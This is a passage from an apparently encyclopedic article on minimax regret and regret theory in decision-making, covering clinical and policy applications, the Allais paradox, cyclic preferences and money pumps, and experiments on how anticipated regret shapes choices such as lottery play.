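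Manski (2011) replies that a violation matters only if it harms welfare. Minimax regret never selects a dominated option when its choice is unique, and when several options tie, at least one of them is normally undominated. But a player who follows the rule may still choose a dominated option from a tie. In an example from Galeazzi and Marti's *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player cannot assign a precise probability to an opponent's move. One option yields 5 or 0 depending on that move, and it ties with another that yields 3 or 0 under the same two moves. The player may choose the second, although the first dominates it.

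Even in the unique case, avoiding dominated options is a low standard. Maize, wheat and millet all meet it, so it doesn't determine which to plant. In the coin toss example, decision x also meets it, since neither y nor z alone dominates x. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2024) found a large class of policy problems in which every decision rule, however strange, meets the standard. Manski has shown that the menu effect does not lead to one particular kind of mistake. The better argument for wheat is that it guarantees losing no more than 12, and this argument is stronger the less the farmer knows about the weather.

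### Choosing treatments and policies from data

Researchers recommend minimax regret mainly for medicine and public policy. In a clinical trial, the unknown state is how well each treatment works. A decision rule specifies in advance which treatment to choose for every possible set of trial results. Its regret in a given state is the loss from choosing the worse treatment, averaged over all the samples the trial might produce.

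Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, argues that regret is a better guide for doctors than the usual hypothesis test. By convention, a test allows a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, but a 10–20% chance of missing one that is better. The theory of testing doesn't explain why a patient should prefer that balance. A test also treats an error that causes the patient a small loss the same as one that causes a large loss, whereas regret accounts for the size of the loss. Manski recommends using maximum regret to measure how informative a trial is.

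Maximin performs badly here because it ignores the data, as Savage's ladder illustrated. Montiel Olea and colleagues found that, in their policy problems, it keeps the existing policy regardless of the evidence. Minimax regret usually uses the data. When a trial has groups of equal size, it comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result.

Minimax regret does not always make use of data, though. *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) gives an example where minimax regret suffers from the pessimism that Savage had attributed to maximin, while maximin does not. Manski describes another case, in which patients differ on a continuous characteristic and the researcher assumes nothing about how the treatment effect varies with it. One patient's result then gives no information about the next patient, so the trial data do not affect the rule's choice.

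The rule can also pick the option with the worse record. Manski applies it to sentencing in Utah, where judges had given 89% of offenders sentence B and 11% sentence A. The outcome was good for 41% of those given B and 23% of those given A. B would clearly be better if judges had assigned sentences at random. If nothing is known about how the offenders would have done under the other sentence, however, everyone who received B might have done well under A. The largest regret is then 0.55 for B and 0.45 for A, so the rule picks A. If the state can divide offenders between the two sentences, giving B to 45% of them lowers the largest regret to about 0.25.

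Choosing A here depends entirely on assuming nothing about the missing outcomes. Anyone with even modest reasons to think the recorded difference is real should add that information before applying the rule, as the farmer did with the weather probabilities.

Minimax regret has another difficulty in problems where even unlimited data would not settle which choice is right. Montiel Olea and colleagues found that when the data leave enough unresolved, infinitely many plans share the smallest maximum regret. All of these plans randomise for at least some results, and they can lead to quite different policies from the same data. Since governments may find it hard to randomise a policy, the three economists identify the plan that randomises least often.

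### When the data arrive

Lim and Park call a rule *dynamically consistent* if the chooser, after seeing the trial data, still wants to follow the plan made before the trial. Expected utility with a single prior has this property. Lim and Park show that minimax regret often lacks it, at least for people who interpret data in conventional ways.

Their main example uses a plan that Stoye derived in 2009 for trials that assign each patient by a fair coin toss. Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients recovered on the old treatment (55%) and 99 of 100 recovered on the new one (99%). The plan scores each treatment by subtracting half the number of patients who received it from the number who recovered. The old treatment scores 50 and the new one scores 49, so the plan recommends the old one.

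The least favourable prior explains this. One such prior gives equal weight to two mirror-image states, in which one treatment's recovery rate is just above one half and the other's is just below. If those were the only possibilities, a recovery on the new treatment would be exactly as informative as a failure on the old one. The trial has 549 results of those two kinds and 551 that are failures on the new treatment or recoveries on the old one, which narrowly favours the old treatment. Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior for this problem puts all its weight on states where the two rates differ by about 0.023. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of 0.019. The plan protects against mistakes in near-ties, where they are hardest to avoid, but it prescribes the choice that would suit a near-tie even after the data have ruled one out.

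A fair coin would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly, so this case alone is weak evidence about practice. Lim and Park therefore examined an experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. Most of the men underestimated how many others supported women working outside the home. Telling them the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23.5% to 32%. Lim and Park divided the men into many small subgroups and applied the minimax regret plan to each. In 18 subgroups, the plan would have withheld the information even though a conventional test supported providing it, at the 5% level in 2 subgroups and at the 10% level in the other 16.

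In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed up, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not receive it. Subtracting half of each group's size from its number of sign-ups gives −8 and −7, so the plan withholds the information. Sign-ups were rare in both groups, and the information scored lower because more men had received it.

The 18 cases show the same defect at ordinary sample sizes, since an accidental difference in group size can outweigh the difference in results. They do not show that the information worked for those particular men, because the subgroups overlap and searching so many of them will produce some significant results by chance.

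Lim and Park's remedy is to apply minimax regret after seeing the data, considering only the states that the data leave plausible. In the Saudi case, this means providing the information wherever the estimated effect is positive. Their full criterion then averages over the data that might arrive, so the chooser needs probabilities for those data but not for the underlying states. The rule therefore loses part of its appeal, which was that it needed no probabilities. If the chooser can pick any plan, however, those probabilities do not affect what to do once the data arrive.

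Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, use minimax regret to decide whether to gather more data. A researcher with an estimate of a policy's effect can recommend the policy, reject it, or pay for a follow-up study. The best plan is to act on a clearly positive or negative estimate and to pay for the study in between. From this they derive the "A-value", the cost at which another study stops being worthwhile. It depends on the estimate, its standard error, and the precision of the follow-up.

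They calculated it for 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout and a follow-up as precise as the original. The median A-value was about $3,500, but the mean was about $310,000 because a few programmes had very uncertain effects. If each follow-up cost $500,000, the rule would recommend one for only three programmes. Used this way, the worst case puts a dollar value on uncertainty about a programme's effects. Because the choice is always among the same few actions, nobody can change the result by adding a decoy option.

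### How the rule performs in random problems

A worst-case guarantee is little guide to how a rule performs in ordinary cases. Anderson and Zachary simulated decisions with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin, 0.329 under minimax regret, and 0.325 for the option with the lowest expected cost. Minimax regret therefore exceeded the lowest average by about a fifth as much as maximin did.

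A larger set of simulations treated decision rules as traits competing in an evolving population. Each run generated 10,000 random problems with 2 to 15 options and payoffs up to 50 or 100. In each problem, all the decision makers held the same beliefs, which consisted of two, three or seven randomly drawn probability distributions. The expected utility maximisers used the average of these distributions. The others applied maximin or one of the two hybrid forms of minimax regret described above, which measure regret either from the best result in each state or as the shortfall in expected utility. Some problems were two-player games, and others were individual decisions.

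In individual decisions where the truth lay within the range of the beliefs, expected utility did best in every setting except the simplest, with two options and two distributions, where it tied with the shortfall version of minimax regret. That version generally came second. When the truth lay outside that range, the results resembled those of the games, and the version of minimax regret based on the best result in each state did slightly better than expected utility in some problems with few options, though the difference was rarely statistically significant. With five or more options, expected utility led, and its lead grew with the number of distributions. Maximin usually came last, although it sometimes overtook the shortfall version in games with many options and many distributions.

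The design favours expected utility because, when the truth lies within the range of the beliefs, their average is a sensible estimate of it, and someone with a sensible estimate has little need of minimax regret. The comparison between minimax regret and maximin is fairer because neither rule averages the distributions, and minimax regret nearly always did better than maximin.

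## Regret theory: when large regrets count for more

Minimax regret depends only on an option's largest regret. Regret theory, the pairwise rule whose function *f* grows faster than linearly, counts the difference in every state but gives large differences more than proportional weight. David Bell published it in 1982, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published it independently the same year. They meant it first as a description of how people choose. Someone who picks one of two options may regret it if the other would have turned out better, or rejoice if the other would have turned out worse. The theory assumes that people anticipate these feelings and that large shortfalls hurt disproportionately.

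The examples below use *f*(*d*) = *d*³, so a difference of 4 counts as 64, eight times as much as a difference of 2.

The weighting also affects how to measure utilities. When a person compares a sure result with a 60–40 lottery, their answer depends on *f* as well as on the utilities. Using a fair coin toss avoids this problem, because the possible gain and the possible loss relative to the sure result are equally likely, so they balance only if they are the same size, whatever the shape of *f*.

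### The choices it was built to explain

Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Suppose utility equals money, and a ticket costs 2 and gives a 1% chance of winning 100. Compared with not buying, the buyer is ahead by 98 with probability 1% and behind by 2 with probability 99%. An insurance policy that costs 2 and covers a 1% chance of losing 100 gives the same differences. If each difference is cubed and multiplied by its probability, the advantage is about 9,412 and the disadvantage about 8. A follower of regret theory therefore buys both, although each costs 1 more than it returns on average. Someone who maximises expected utility and is cautious at every level of wealth might buy the insurance but would never buy the ticket.

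The French economist Maurice Allais devised a case that is harder for expected utility to explain. People choose first between lotteries I and II, then between III and IV.

| Lottery | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| II | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| III | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| IV | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Most people choose I over II and IV over III. No set of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility, because switching from I to II and switching from III to IV both replace an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

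If the three prizes have utilities of 0, 10 and 14, expected utility favours II over I (10.3 against 10) and IV over III (1.4 against 1.1). With cubed differences, option I's advantage of 10 in the 1% of cases where II pays nothing contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Option II's advantage of 4 in the 10% of cases where it pays $5 million contributes only 0.1 × 64 = 6.4, so the rule favours I over II.

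For III and IV, suppose that a separate draw settles each lottery.

| IV pays | III pays | Probability | Difference in IV's favour | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | nothing | 8.9% | 14 | 244.2 |
| $5 million | $1 million | 1.1% | 4 | 0.7 |
| nothing | $1 million | 9.9% | −10 | −99 |

In the remaining cases both pay nothing. IV wins easily, and the two choices together match what most people do.

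Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, show that this explanation works only if the step from nothing to $1 million is worth more than the step from $1 million to $5 million, and a large difference counts for more than the two smaller ones that make it up. Here 14³ is 2,744, while 10³ and 4³ add up to only 1,064. In one version of their model, people who start with less than about $21,000 choose I and IV, while richer people choose II and IV, which expected utility allows. The model also fits reports that the paradox can vanish when the prizes are small.

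The explanation depends on the separate draws, however. Suppose instead that one draw from 100 numbered tickets settles every lottery.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| II | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| III | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| IV | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

I and II now pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do III and IV, so those tickets don't affect either comparison. The two comparisons are identical on the remaining tickets, and under regret theory people choose I and III. People's choices fit expected utility better when they see the lotteries laid out in columns like these, as regret theory predicts if they read each column as a single event. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan assume separate draws even in this layout, and conclude that these people were not using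 regret theory.

### What the weighting can cost

Cubing the differences can lead someone who values only the results to choose an option with a much lower expected utility. Suppose there are nine equally likely states. Option F gives a utility of 90 in one state and 0 in the others, while option G gives 0 in that state and 44 in each of the other eight. F's single advantage counts as 90³ = 729,000, and G's eight advantages add up to 8 × 44³ = 681,472. A follower of the theory therefore chooses F, even though its expected utility is 10 and G's is 39.1.

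This example is close to the worst case for the cube function. The expected utility lost in a choice between two options cannot exceed a third of the largest difference between them in any state, which here is 30. A steeper function would raise that limit.

The loss can come arbitrarily close to 100% of the available expected utility. If F gave 90 in only one of 1,001 equally likely states, and G gave 8.9 in all the others, the chooser would still pick F and lose 99% of the available expected utility.

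### Going round in a circle

Regret theory can also rank three options in a circle. The three states here are equally likely.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

X is ahead of Y by 4 in state 1 and behind by 2 in each of the others. The cubes of these differences are 64, −8 and −8, which average 16, so X beats Y. Comparing Y with Z, and Z with X, gives the same three differences in another order, so Y beats Z and Z beats X. Any function that counts a difference of 4 as more than two differences of 2 gives this cycle.

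A trader can exploit this cycle. Suppose the chooser holds Y, and the trader offers X in exchange for Y and a payment worth 0.5 in utility. The differences are now 3.5, −2.5 and −2.5, and the sum of their cubes is still positive, so the chooser accepts. The trader then offers Z for X, and finally Y for Z, each time for another 0.5. The chooser holds Y again but is worse off by 1.5 in every state. The trader could have charged up to about 0.65 for each swap. Philosophers and economists call this a *money pump*, and many treat it as proof that cyclic preferences are irrational.

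One reply is that the argument relies on comparing options two at a time even after the chooser has seen all three. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extended the theory to larger menus and showed that a person with cyclic pairwise preferences need not keep swapping forever or pay until bankrupt. For example, suppose the chooser adds up each option's margins against the other two. X beats Y by 16 and loses to Z by 16, so its total is zero, as are the totals for Y and Z. The three options tie, so the chooser has no reason to pay for a swap. A trader who reveals the options one at a time could still collect some money at first, but not indefinitely.

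Foresight also limits the loss. A chooser who knows that all three offers are coming will see that accepting Z leads back to Y after two more payments. The chooser prefers X to that outcome and so stops at X, but still makes the first payment, because X minus 0.5 beats Y in a direct comparison.

These replies prevent ruin, but the first payment is already a loss to anyone who cares only about results. X and Y both give 2, 4 or 6 with equal probability. After paying, the chooser has equal chances of 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, so the worst, middle and best results are each 0.5 lower. Between two options, regret theory never picks one that is dominated state by state, but it can pick one whose overall chances are plainly worse because its good results fall in the right states. The chooser gets something for the 0.5 only if they value the comparison itself.

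### Why removing the cycles leaves only expected utility

The cycle does not depend on the cubes or on adding up one term per state. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) proved in *Transitive regret* that transitive regret-based preferences must be expected utility preferences. Their theorem covers any rule that turns each state's pair of results into a degree of regret or rejoicing, then judges the resulting list, with its probabilities, in any continuous way that favours more rejoicing and less regret. It also assumes that the person can compare any two options.

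In the X, Y, Z table, Y is X with its results moved one state along, and Z is Y moved one state further. Since the states are equally likely, each option compares with the next in the same way. If X beats Y, then Y must beat Z and Z must beat X, which is a cycle. The only way to avoid the cycle is to be indifferent among all three. The same reasoning works for any rearrangement of results over equally likely states, because repeating the rearrangement enough times always leads back to the start. Someone with transitive preferences must therefore care only about how likely each result is, not about the state in which it occurs.

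If the matching of results to states makes no difference to the choice, little more is needed to derive expected utility. Suppose two lotteries share a part, as Allais's I and II share an 89% chance of $1 million. The chooser can match the common part with itself, where there is neither regret nor rejoicing, so changing it from $1 million to nothing in both lotteries cannot affect the choice. This is the independence condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which gives expected utility when combined with their other assumptions.

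The published proof needed a repair because its first step, the indifference between options with the same chances, did not list completeness among its assumptions. Chang and Liu (2024) pointed this out in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*. Their simplest counterexample is a person who never regards any option as at least as good as another. This person's preferences are transitive, because there are no rankings to chain together, but the person is not indifferent between any two options.

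In *Errata*, Bikhchandani and Segal restored the missing assumptions, which the main theorem already included. They also admitted that they had come close to assuming the first step by using a form of continuity that treats options as close whenever their overall chances are close. Bikhchandani and Segal (2024), in *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence*, therefore proved that step again using a form that treats options as close only if they are close in nearly every state, so the theorem still holds.

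If the options don't share states and a separate draw settles each lottery, a regret rule can be transitive without being equivalent to expected utility. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan find that, within the additive formula, the rule is transitive only if *f*(*d*) is linear or proportional to *aᵈ* − *a*⁻ᵈ, with *a* greater than 1. With the second function, each lottery has its own score, the average of *aᵘ* divided by the average of *a*⁻ᵘ, where *u* is the utility of the prize. This function can still produce the Allais choices.

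When lotteries are drawn separately, comparing their individual outcomes may also be a mistake. *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2014) describes a gambler who plays roulette instead of craps and loses a bet on black. The gambler is unlikely to compare this loss with each possible roll of the unseen dice, and more likely to regret not having played craps. If the gambler measures regret against the other lottery as a whole, several kinds of transitive preference outside expected utility become possible. In all of them, the rejected lottery matters only through the sum of money that the gambler would find exactly as good, so requiring transitivity removes most of the comparison between the lotteries.

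### Do people choose this way?

The clearest test of regret theory is to keep the probabilities of each option's results fixed and change only which results occur together. If people's choices change in response, psychologists and economists call this a *juxtaposition effect*. Expected utility theory and most of its rivals predict no such effect.

Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Probability and Juxtaposition Effects*, used the common ratio effect in an early test. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but switch to the larger prize when both probabilities are divided by four. They might switch because they misjudge small probabilities, or because the change alters which outcomes of the two options occur together. The experiment separated these explanations, using real gains in some problems and real losses in others.

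Experiments of this kind found apparent juxtaposition effects, but they had a flaw in common. Suppose P gives a 30% chance of 10 and Q gives a 50% chance of 6, so that both have an expected utility of 3. There are two ways to match them:

| Matching | Chances of the columns | P pays | Q pays | Choice under regret theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wins overlap | 30%, 20%, 50% | 10, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 0 | Q |
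| The wins never coincide | 30%, 50%, 20% | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0 | P |

Regret theory could explain why a participant prefers Q when the wins overlap and P when they don't, but so could the *event-splitting effect*, in which people give a result more weight because it appears more often on the page. When the wins overlap, Q's prize of 6 fills two columns instead of one, so this effect could produce the same switch without any thought of regret. Regret theory does not predict the effect, since splitting a column into two smaller ones does not change the weighted sum.

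Starmer and Sugden tested for the two effects separately in *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects* (1993) and concluded that event splitting largely accounted for the earlier findings. Humphrey (1995), in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?*, repeated the comparison with both complete and incomplete information and confirmed this conclusion.

Event splitting also affects the Allais choices. Splitting the outcomes eliminated the paradox in an experiment reported in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*. This weakens the support for regret theory from the ticket layout above, because showing Allais's lotteries in columns splits the certain $1 million in lottery I into three entries. A return to consistent choices could therefore come from the splitting as easily as from the matching.

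When an experiment describes lotteries only by their chances, the researcher has to choose how to match the results of one lottery with those of another before regret theory predicts anything. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), which compares eight simple rules for risky choice, treats the lotteries as separate draws. It notes that on some menus the regret rule would recommend something different if the worst result of one lottery were matched with the worst of the other, and so on up to the best. That matching would remove every difference between X, Y and Z. Unless the experiment showed participants the states, a regret rule may therefore fit their choices badly because the researcher chose the wrong matching, rather than because the rule has the wrong psychology.

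Cycles are a more distinctive test, because the theorem implies that any regret theory other than expected utility must produce them for some options that share states. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden reported significant numbers of cycles in 1989 and 1991, mostly in the direction that regret theory predicts. Starmer and Sugden later pointed out that event splitting or the way the choices were presented might also explain the cycles.

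Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, measured each participant's utilities and regret function, then constructed choices in which regret theory, given those measurements, predicted a cycle. They observed few cycles and could not rule out that these were random errors. This is stronger evidence against regret theory than finding no cycles in a standard set of lotteries, because the theory might not have predicted any there for a given participant.

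It doesn't follow that the participants had stable, transitive preferences. In *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, Rubinstein and Segal (2012) consider a person who compares two lotteries by imagining one random result from each and choosing the lottery with the higher result. The person imagines new results for each pair. Suppose one lottery always pays 2, a second pays 4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 1, and a third pays 3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0. The person's three choices form a cycle with probability 8/27, or about 30%, which is the highest probability possible for any three lotteries with no prizes in common. This person would therefore choose consistently most of the time, despite having no settled preferences.

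## When avoiding regret is part of what is valued

Every loss counted so far assumes a farmer who wants a good harvest and nothing else. But missing out hurts, and people who expect that pain may reasonably want to avoid it. Loomes and Sugden defended regret theory on these grounds in 1982, saying they could not see why someone who feels regret would be irrational to allow for it consistently. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

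1. Felt regret is unpleasant.
2. What is unpleasant for the decision maker lowers the decision maker's utility.
3. A regret-based rule steers the decision maker away from felt regret.
4. So following the rule serves the decision maker.

Few people would deny the first premise. In *The use of crying over spilled milk*, Zeelenberg (1999) describes regret as a sinking feeling, with an urge to kick oneself and undo the choice. The paper also cites a study of everyday speech in which people named regret more often than any emotion except love.

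The second premise is plausible when people choose for themselves, but it does not help when they choose for others. When a doctor chooses for a patient, the doctor may feel the regret, but the patient lives with the result. Zeelenberg cites an argument by the decision researchers John Hershey and Jonathan Baron that people choosing for others should ignore their own regrets. So in medicine and public policy, minimax regret has to be justified by the limit it sets on the loss, not by anyone's feelings.

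The third premise is the weakest. The rules use calculated regret, which exists whether or not anyone learns of it. Someone who turns down a job, for example, rarely finds out how it would have gone.

### Finding out what might have been

If people want to avoid feeling regret, their choices should depend on what they expect to learn. Zeelenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Consequences of regret aversion*, tested this in three experiments. Participants chose between two equally attractive gambles, one riskier than the other, and always learned the result of the gamble they chose. One group knew they would also learn the result of the safer gamble, whatever they chose. Most of them chose the safer one, so they never saw how the riskier one had turned out. Another group knew they would always learn the result of the riskier gamble, and they chose that one more often. The feedback did not change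 the possible payoffs or the regrets calculated from them, so a rule based on those regrets would have selected the same gamble for both groups.

Felt and calculated regret can even favour opposite choices. Van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2011), in *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets*, offered people a bonus for swapping their lottery ticket for another. Many refused. Minimax regret favours the swap because someone who keeps the ticket could miss both the prize and the bonus, while someone who swaps could miss the prize but would still have the bonus. More people swapped when the tickets came in sealed envelopes, which prevented them from recognising a number they had given away.

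The Dutch Postcode Lottery, described in *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2008), provides this kind of feedback on a national scale. The ticket number is the player's postcode, which about 19 households share. Each week the lottery draws a postcode and pays €12,500 for every ticket held there, and one of the winners also gets a BMW. Anyone in that postcode without a ticket knows they would have won with one. About 30% of the Dutch population played in 2005, although at least half the revenue had to go to charity, so players as a group could win back no more than half of what they paid.

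Zeelenberg and Pieters (2004), in *Consequences of regret aversion in real life*, compared this lottery with the Dutch State Lottery, which does not tell non-players whether they would have won. Their four studies included street interviews with 100 people and a survey of 400 players, 200 from each lottery. They concluded that anticipated regret influences the decision to play because non-players get this feedback. However, the players had chosen their own lottery, so differences between the two groups may have other causes. In *Locked into gambling*, Wolfson and Briggs surveyed 485 people in England. People who always played the same numbers were more inclined to enter a new midweek draw, and dreaded seeing those numbers come up when they had no ticket, but they may simply have been keener on lotteries.

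Controlled experiments have found weaker effects. Araujo, Imas and Wilson (2024), in *Limits on Regret as a Tool for Incentive Design*, asked 320 students how much money they would give up to enter a lottery with an expected value of $0.61. Half had a fixed ticket, so they would learn whether it had won even if they stayed out. The others received a ticket only if they entered.

| | Value without feedback on a missed lottery | Value with feedback |
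|---|---|---|
| One price for all 30 rounds | 58.5% of expected value | 64.5% |
| First price, when free to change it each round | 92.3% | 81.3% |

The first difference is in the direction regret predicts, but it is small enough to be due to chance. The second is in the opposite direction. The three economists suggest that students entered the ordinary lottery partly to learn about it, and that feedback let them learn without entering. A version with shared tickets, modelled on the postcode lottery, did worst of the feedback versions over repeated rounds. An online experiment with 981 participants found no effect of feedback.

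Curiosity may also explain some of the earlier findings. *Regret Avoidance* reports seven experiments, with 538 participants, in which people took more risks when they expected feedback, even when the risky option paid less. This happened right after the instructions, before any feedback, so participants could not have learned it from experience. The researchers suggest that curiosity caused the change when people expected to see only the result of their own choice, and that regret avoidance caused it when they expected to see the results of both options.

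Missing out may also hurt less than people fear. Kuhn and colleagues surveyed households six months after the postcode draws. Non-players in winning postcodes, where an average of 8.5 households had won, were no less happy than non-players nearby. They were also less likely to have started playing the lottery since, although painful regret should have made them more likely to. They may have been unhappy for a few weeks before the survey, but someone who buys tickets for years to avoid that pain may be paying too much.

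Zeelenberg concludes that taking regret into account can be rational for people who choose for themselves and correctly predict when they will feel regret and how strongly. Two studies at the time had found that predicted and actual regret matched quite well. Later research suggests that people tend to overestimate how much regret they will feel.

### How much felt regret can justify

Suppose the farmer passes all these tests and really will feel regret. It still does not follow that wheat is the right crop. Buturak and Evren (2016), in *Choice Overload and Asymmetric Regret*, model felt regret as a cost proportional to calculated regret, with a number *K* for how much it hurts. Averaged over the states, the value of an option is then

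EU(*a*) − *K* · ER(*a*).

In the crop table, expected regret is 18.67 minus expected utility, so expected utility minus *K* times expected regret equals (1 + *K*) · EU(*a*) − 18.67*K*. The order of the crops is the same for any *K*. With *K* = 1, maize is worth 7.33, wheat 5.33 and millet −1.33. Maize's lead over wheat is then twice its lead in expected utility alone, so a farmer who feels regret in proportion to the shortfall has more reason to plant maize.

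Wheat becomes the best crop only if large regrets hurt disproportionately. If the pain grows with the square of the regret, wheat overtakes maize once a regret of 16 hurts as much as losing about 10.5 from the harvest. If every regret hurts equally, whatever its size, wheat never overtakes maize, but millet does once a regret hurts more than losing 13 from the harvest. The right crop therefore depends on how the farmer's pain varies with the size of the regret, and minimax regret doesn't account for this or for how often the pain would occur. Even a farmer who dreads the largest regrets has little reason to give up maize if dry years come once in a century.

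Proportional regret can still change a decision if one option is exempt from it. Buturak and Evren assume that people do not expect to regret the default, which is what they get if they choose nothing. In their example, a shopper does not know whether she will prefer rose jam or hibiscus jam. The one she prefers will be worth 5 and the other 1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the shop sells only one of them, it is worth 3 on average and she buys it. If the shop sells both, she has an even chance of picking the wrong one and falling short by 4. With *K* = 2, regret subtracts 8 if she picks the wrong one, or 4 on average, so either jam is worth −1 and she buys neither.

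If she would actually feel the regret, leaving is better than buying. If she would never taste the other jam or think about it again, leaving is a mistake, because she gives up something worth 3 to avoid regret she would not have felt.

### Writing the regret into the result

Counting felt regret as a harm amounts to including it in the result. "Wheat in a wet year", worth 18, becomes "wheat in a wet year, having passed up maize", worth perhaps 12. With these revised values, a farmer who plants wheat may be maximising expected utility after all.

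The objection mentioned earlier is that fine enough descriptions can make almost any choices look consistent. Regret theory allows a person to pick X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. If "X, having refused Y" and "X, having refused Z" count as different results, no result appears in more than one of the three choices, so the choices don't violate transitivity.

The philosopher John Broome replied in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two results count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But when offered a choice between home and the mountains, he picks the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. If the cowardice makes it rational to prefer staying at home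 after turning down Rome to staying at home after turning down the mountains, these are different results and Maurice's preferences are consistent. If not, they are the same result and his preferences form a cycle.

By this standard, a farmer who will lose sleep over the maize may count that as part of the result, because losing sleep is a reason to prefer one harvest to another of the same size. The gap of 12 in the table does not by itself justify counting regret if the farmer will feel none and nobody else will judge them.

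Broome's reply requires someone to decide which preferences are rational before the theory can find fault with any of them, so it is unavailable to those who think, with David Hume, that reason cannot criticise a person's basic desires. Savage's theorem also poses a difficulty, because it requires preferences over every assignment of results to states. One such assignment puts "wheat, having passed up a better maize harvest" in a dry year, when the maize would have failed. No option could produce that, so a farmer who includes regret in the results can't rely on the theorem in its original form to justify maximising expected utility.

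### Doing better than someone else

Some people have reasons other than feelings to care about comparisons. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, adapt the old joke that a hunter running from a bear only has to outrun the slowest of the other hunters. In their version, the hunters are coming to a blind bend and do not know whether the road beyond it is wet or dry. The first two columns show the distances they would cover.

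| Pace | Wet road | Dry road | Largest regret | Smallest margin over the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Hustle | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Jog | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

The last column is the basis of their rule, *maximin safety*. In each state it measures how far an option is above the worst option on the menu:

S(*a*, *s*) = *u(a, s)* − min over *b* of *u(b, s)*.

The rule then picks the option whose smallest margin is largest. Regret uses the best option in each state as the benchmark, while maximin safety uses the worst. Averaging the margins over the states would give Wedgwood's "relief", which ranks the options as expected utility does. Here maximin safety picks hustling, the only pace that is never the slowest, while minimax regret picks sprinting, which leaves the hunter last on a wet road.

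The different benchmark also changes which extra options can affect the choice. An unchosen option can affect minimax regret only if it is the best in some state, and it can affect maximin safety only if it is the worst in some state. Without jogging on the menu, sprinting and hustling tie, because each is the slower of the two on one kind of road. Adding jogging breaks the tie, even though hustling dominates it. Likewise, maize, wheat and millet in the crop table all have a smallest margin of zero, because each is the worst crop in some kind of year. If the merchant also offers rye, with utilities of 15 in wet years, 8 in dry years and 7 in mild ones, rye becomes the worst crop in mild years, even though wheat dominates it with 18, 10 and 8. Wheat's smallest margin is then its lead of 1 over rye in mild years, while every other crop has a smallest margin of zero, so maximin safety picks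 wheat.

Gulko and Leung see this as a strength, because people do respond to dominated options. In an experiment they describe, 36% of 106 people chose a good pen over $6, and 46% of another 115 people chose it when an ugly pen was also offered. Maximin safety can account for this *decoy effect*, but that does not make the effect sensible, since offering an ugly pen does not make the good one write any better.

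The hunters are different because the other options stand for other people. Maximin safety suits them if somebody actually sprints and somebody else jogs. If nobody jogs, the jogging row should not be in the table. The hunters also don't care how far they are from last place, as long as they avoid it. If escaping counts as 1 and being caught as 0, hustling scores 1 on either road, while sprinting and jogging each score 0 on one of them. Hustling then dominates both, so expected utility is enough to justify it.

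An official whom voters will judge against rivals is in a similar position, but the benchmark depends on what the rivals proposed. Suppose the official chooses one crop for a whole district. If one rival called for maize and another for millet, and voters will compare the harvest with the better of the two, the benchmarks are 30, 16 and 10, as in the regret table. Wheat then keeps the largest shortfall down to 12. If there is only one rival, the official can avoid any shortfall by planting the crop that rival called for, even if it is millet, which has the lowest expected utility of the three. These choices protect the official's job, but the farmers in the district still want the largest harvest. If the three kinds of year are equally likely, wheat gives them 1 less a year on average than maize would.

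### The pill test

To help work out which of these reasons is theirs, decision makers can ask whether they would still want to follow the rule after taking a free pill that removes felt regret and does nothing else.

Some people would refuse the pill because regret teaches them something. Zeelenberg describes a study in which participants sent trucks to an island by bridge or tunnel, and half the trips were late on either route. When participants learned that the other route would have been on time, they later overestimated how often such delays had happened. When they learned that the other route was delayed too, they underestimated how often this had happened. Regret made the mistakes easier to remember but left participants with a false picture of the routes. The test depends only on what the person would choose after taking the pill, not on whether the pill is worth taking.

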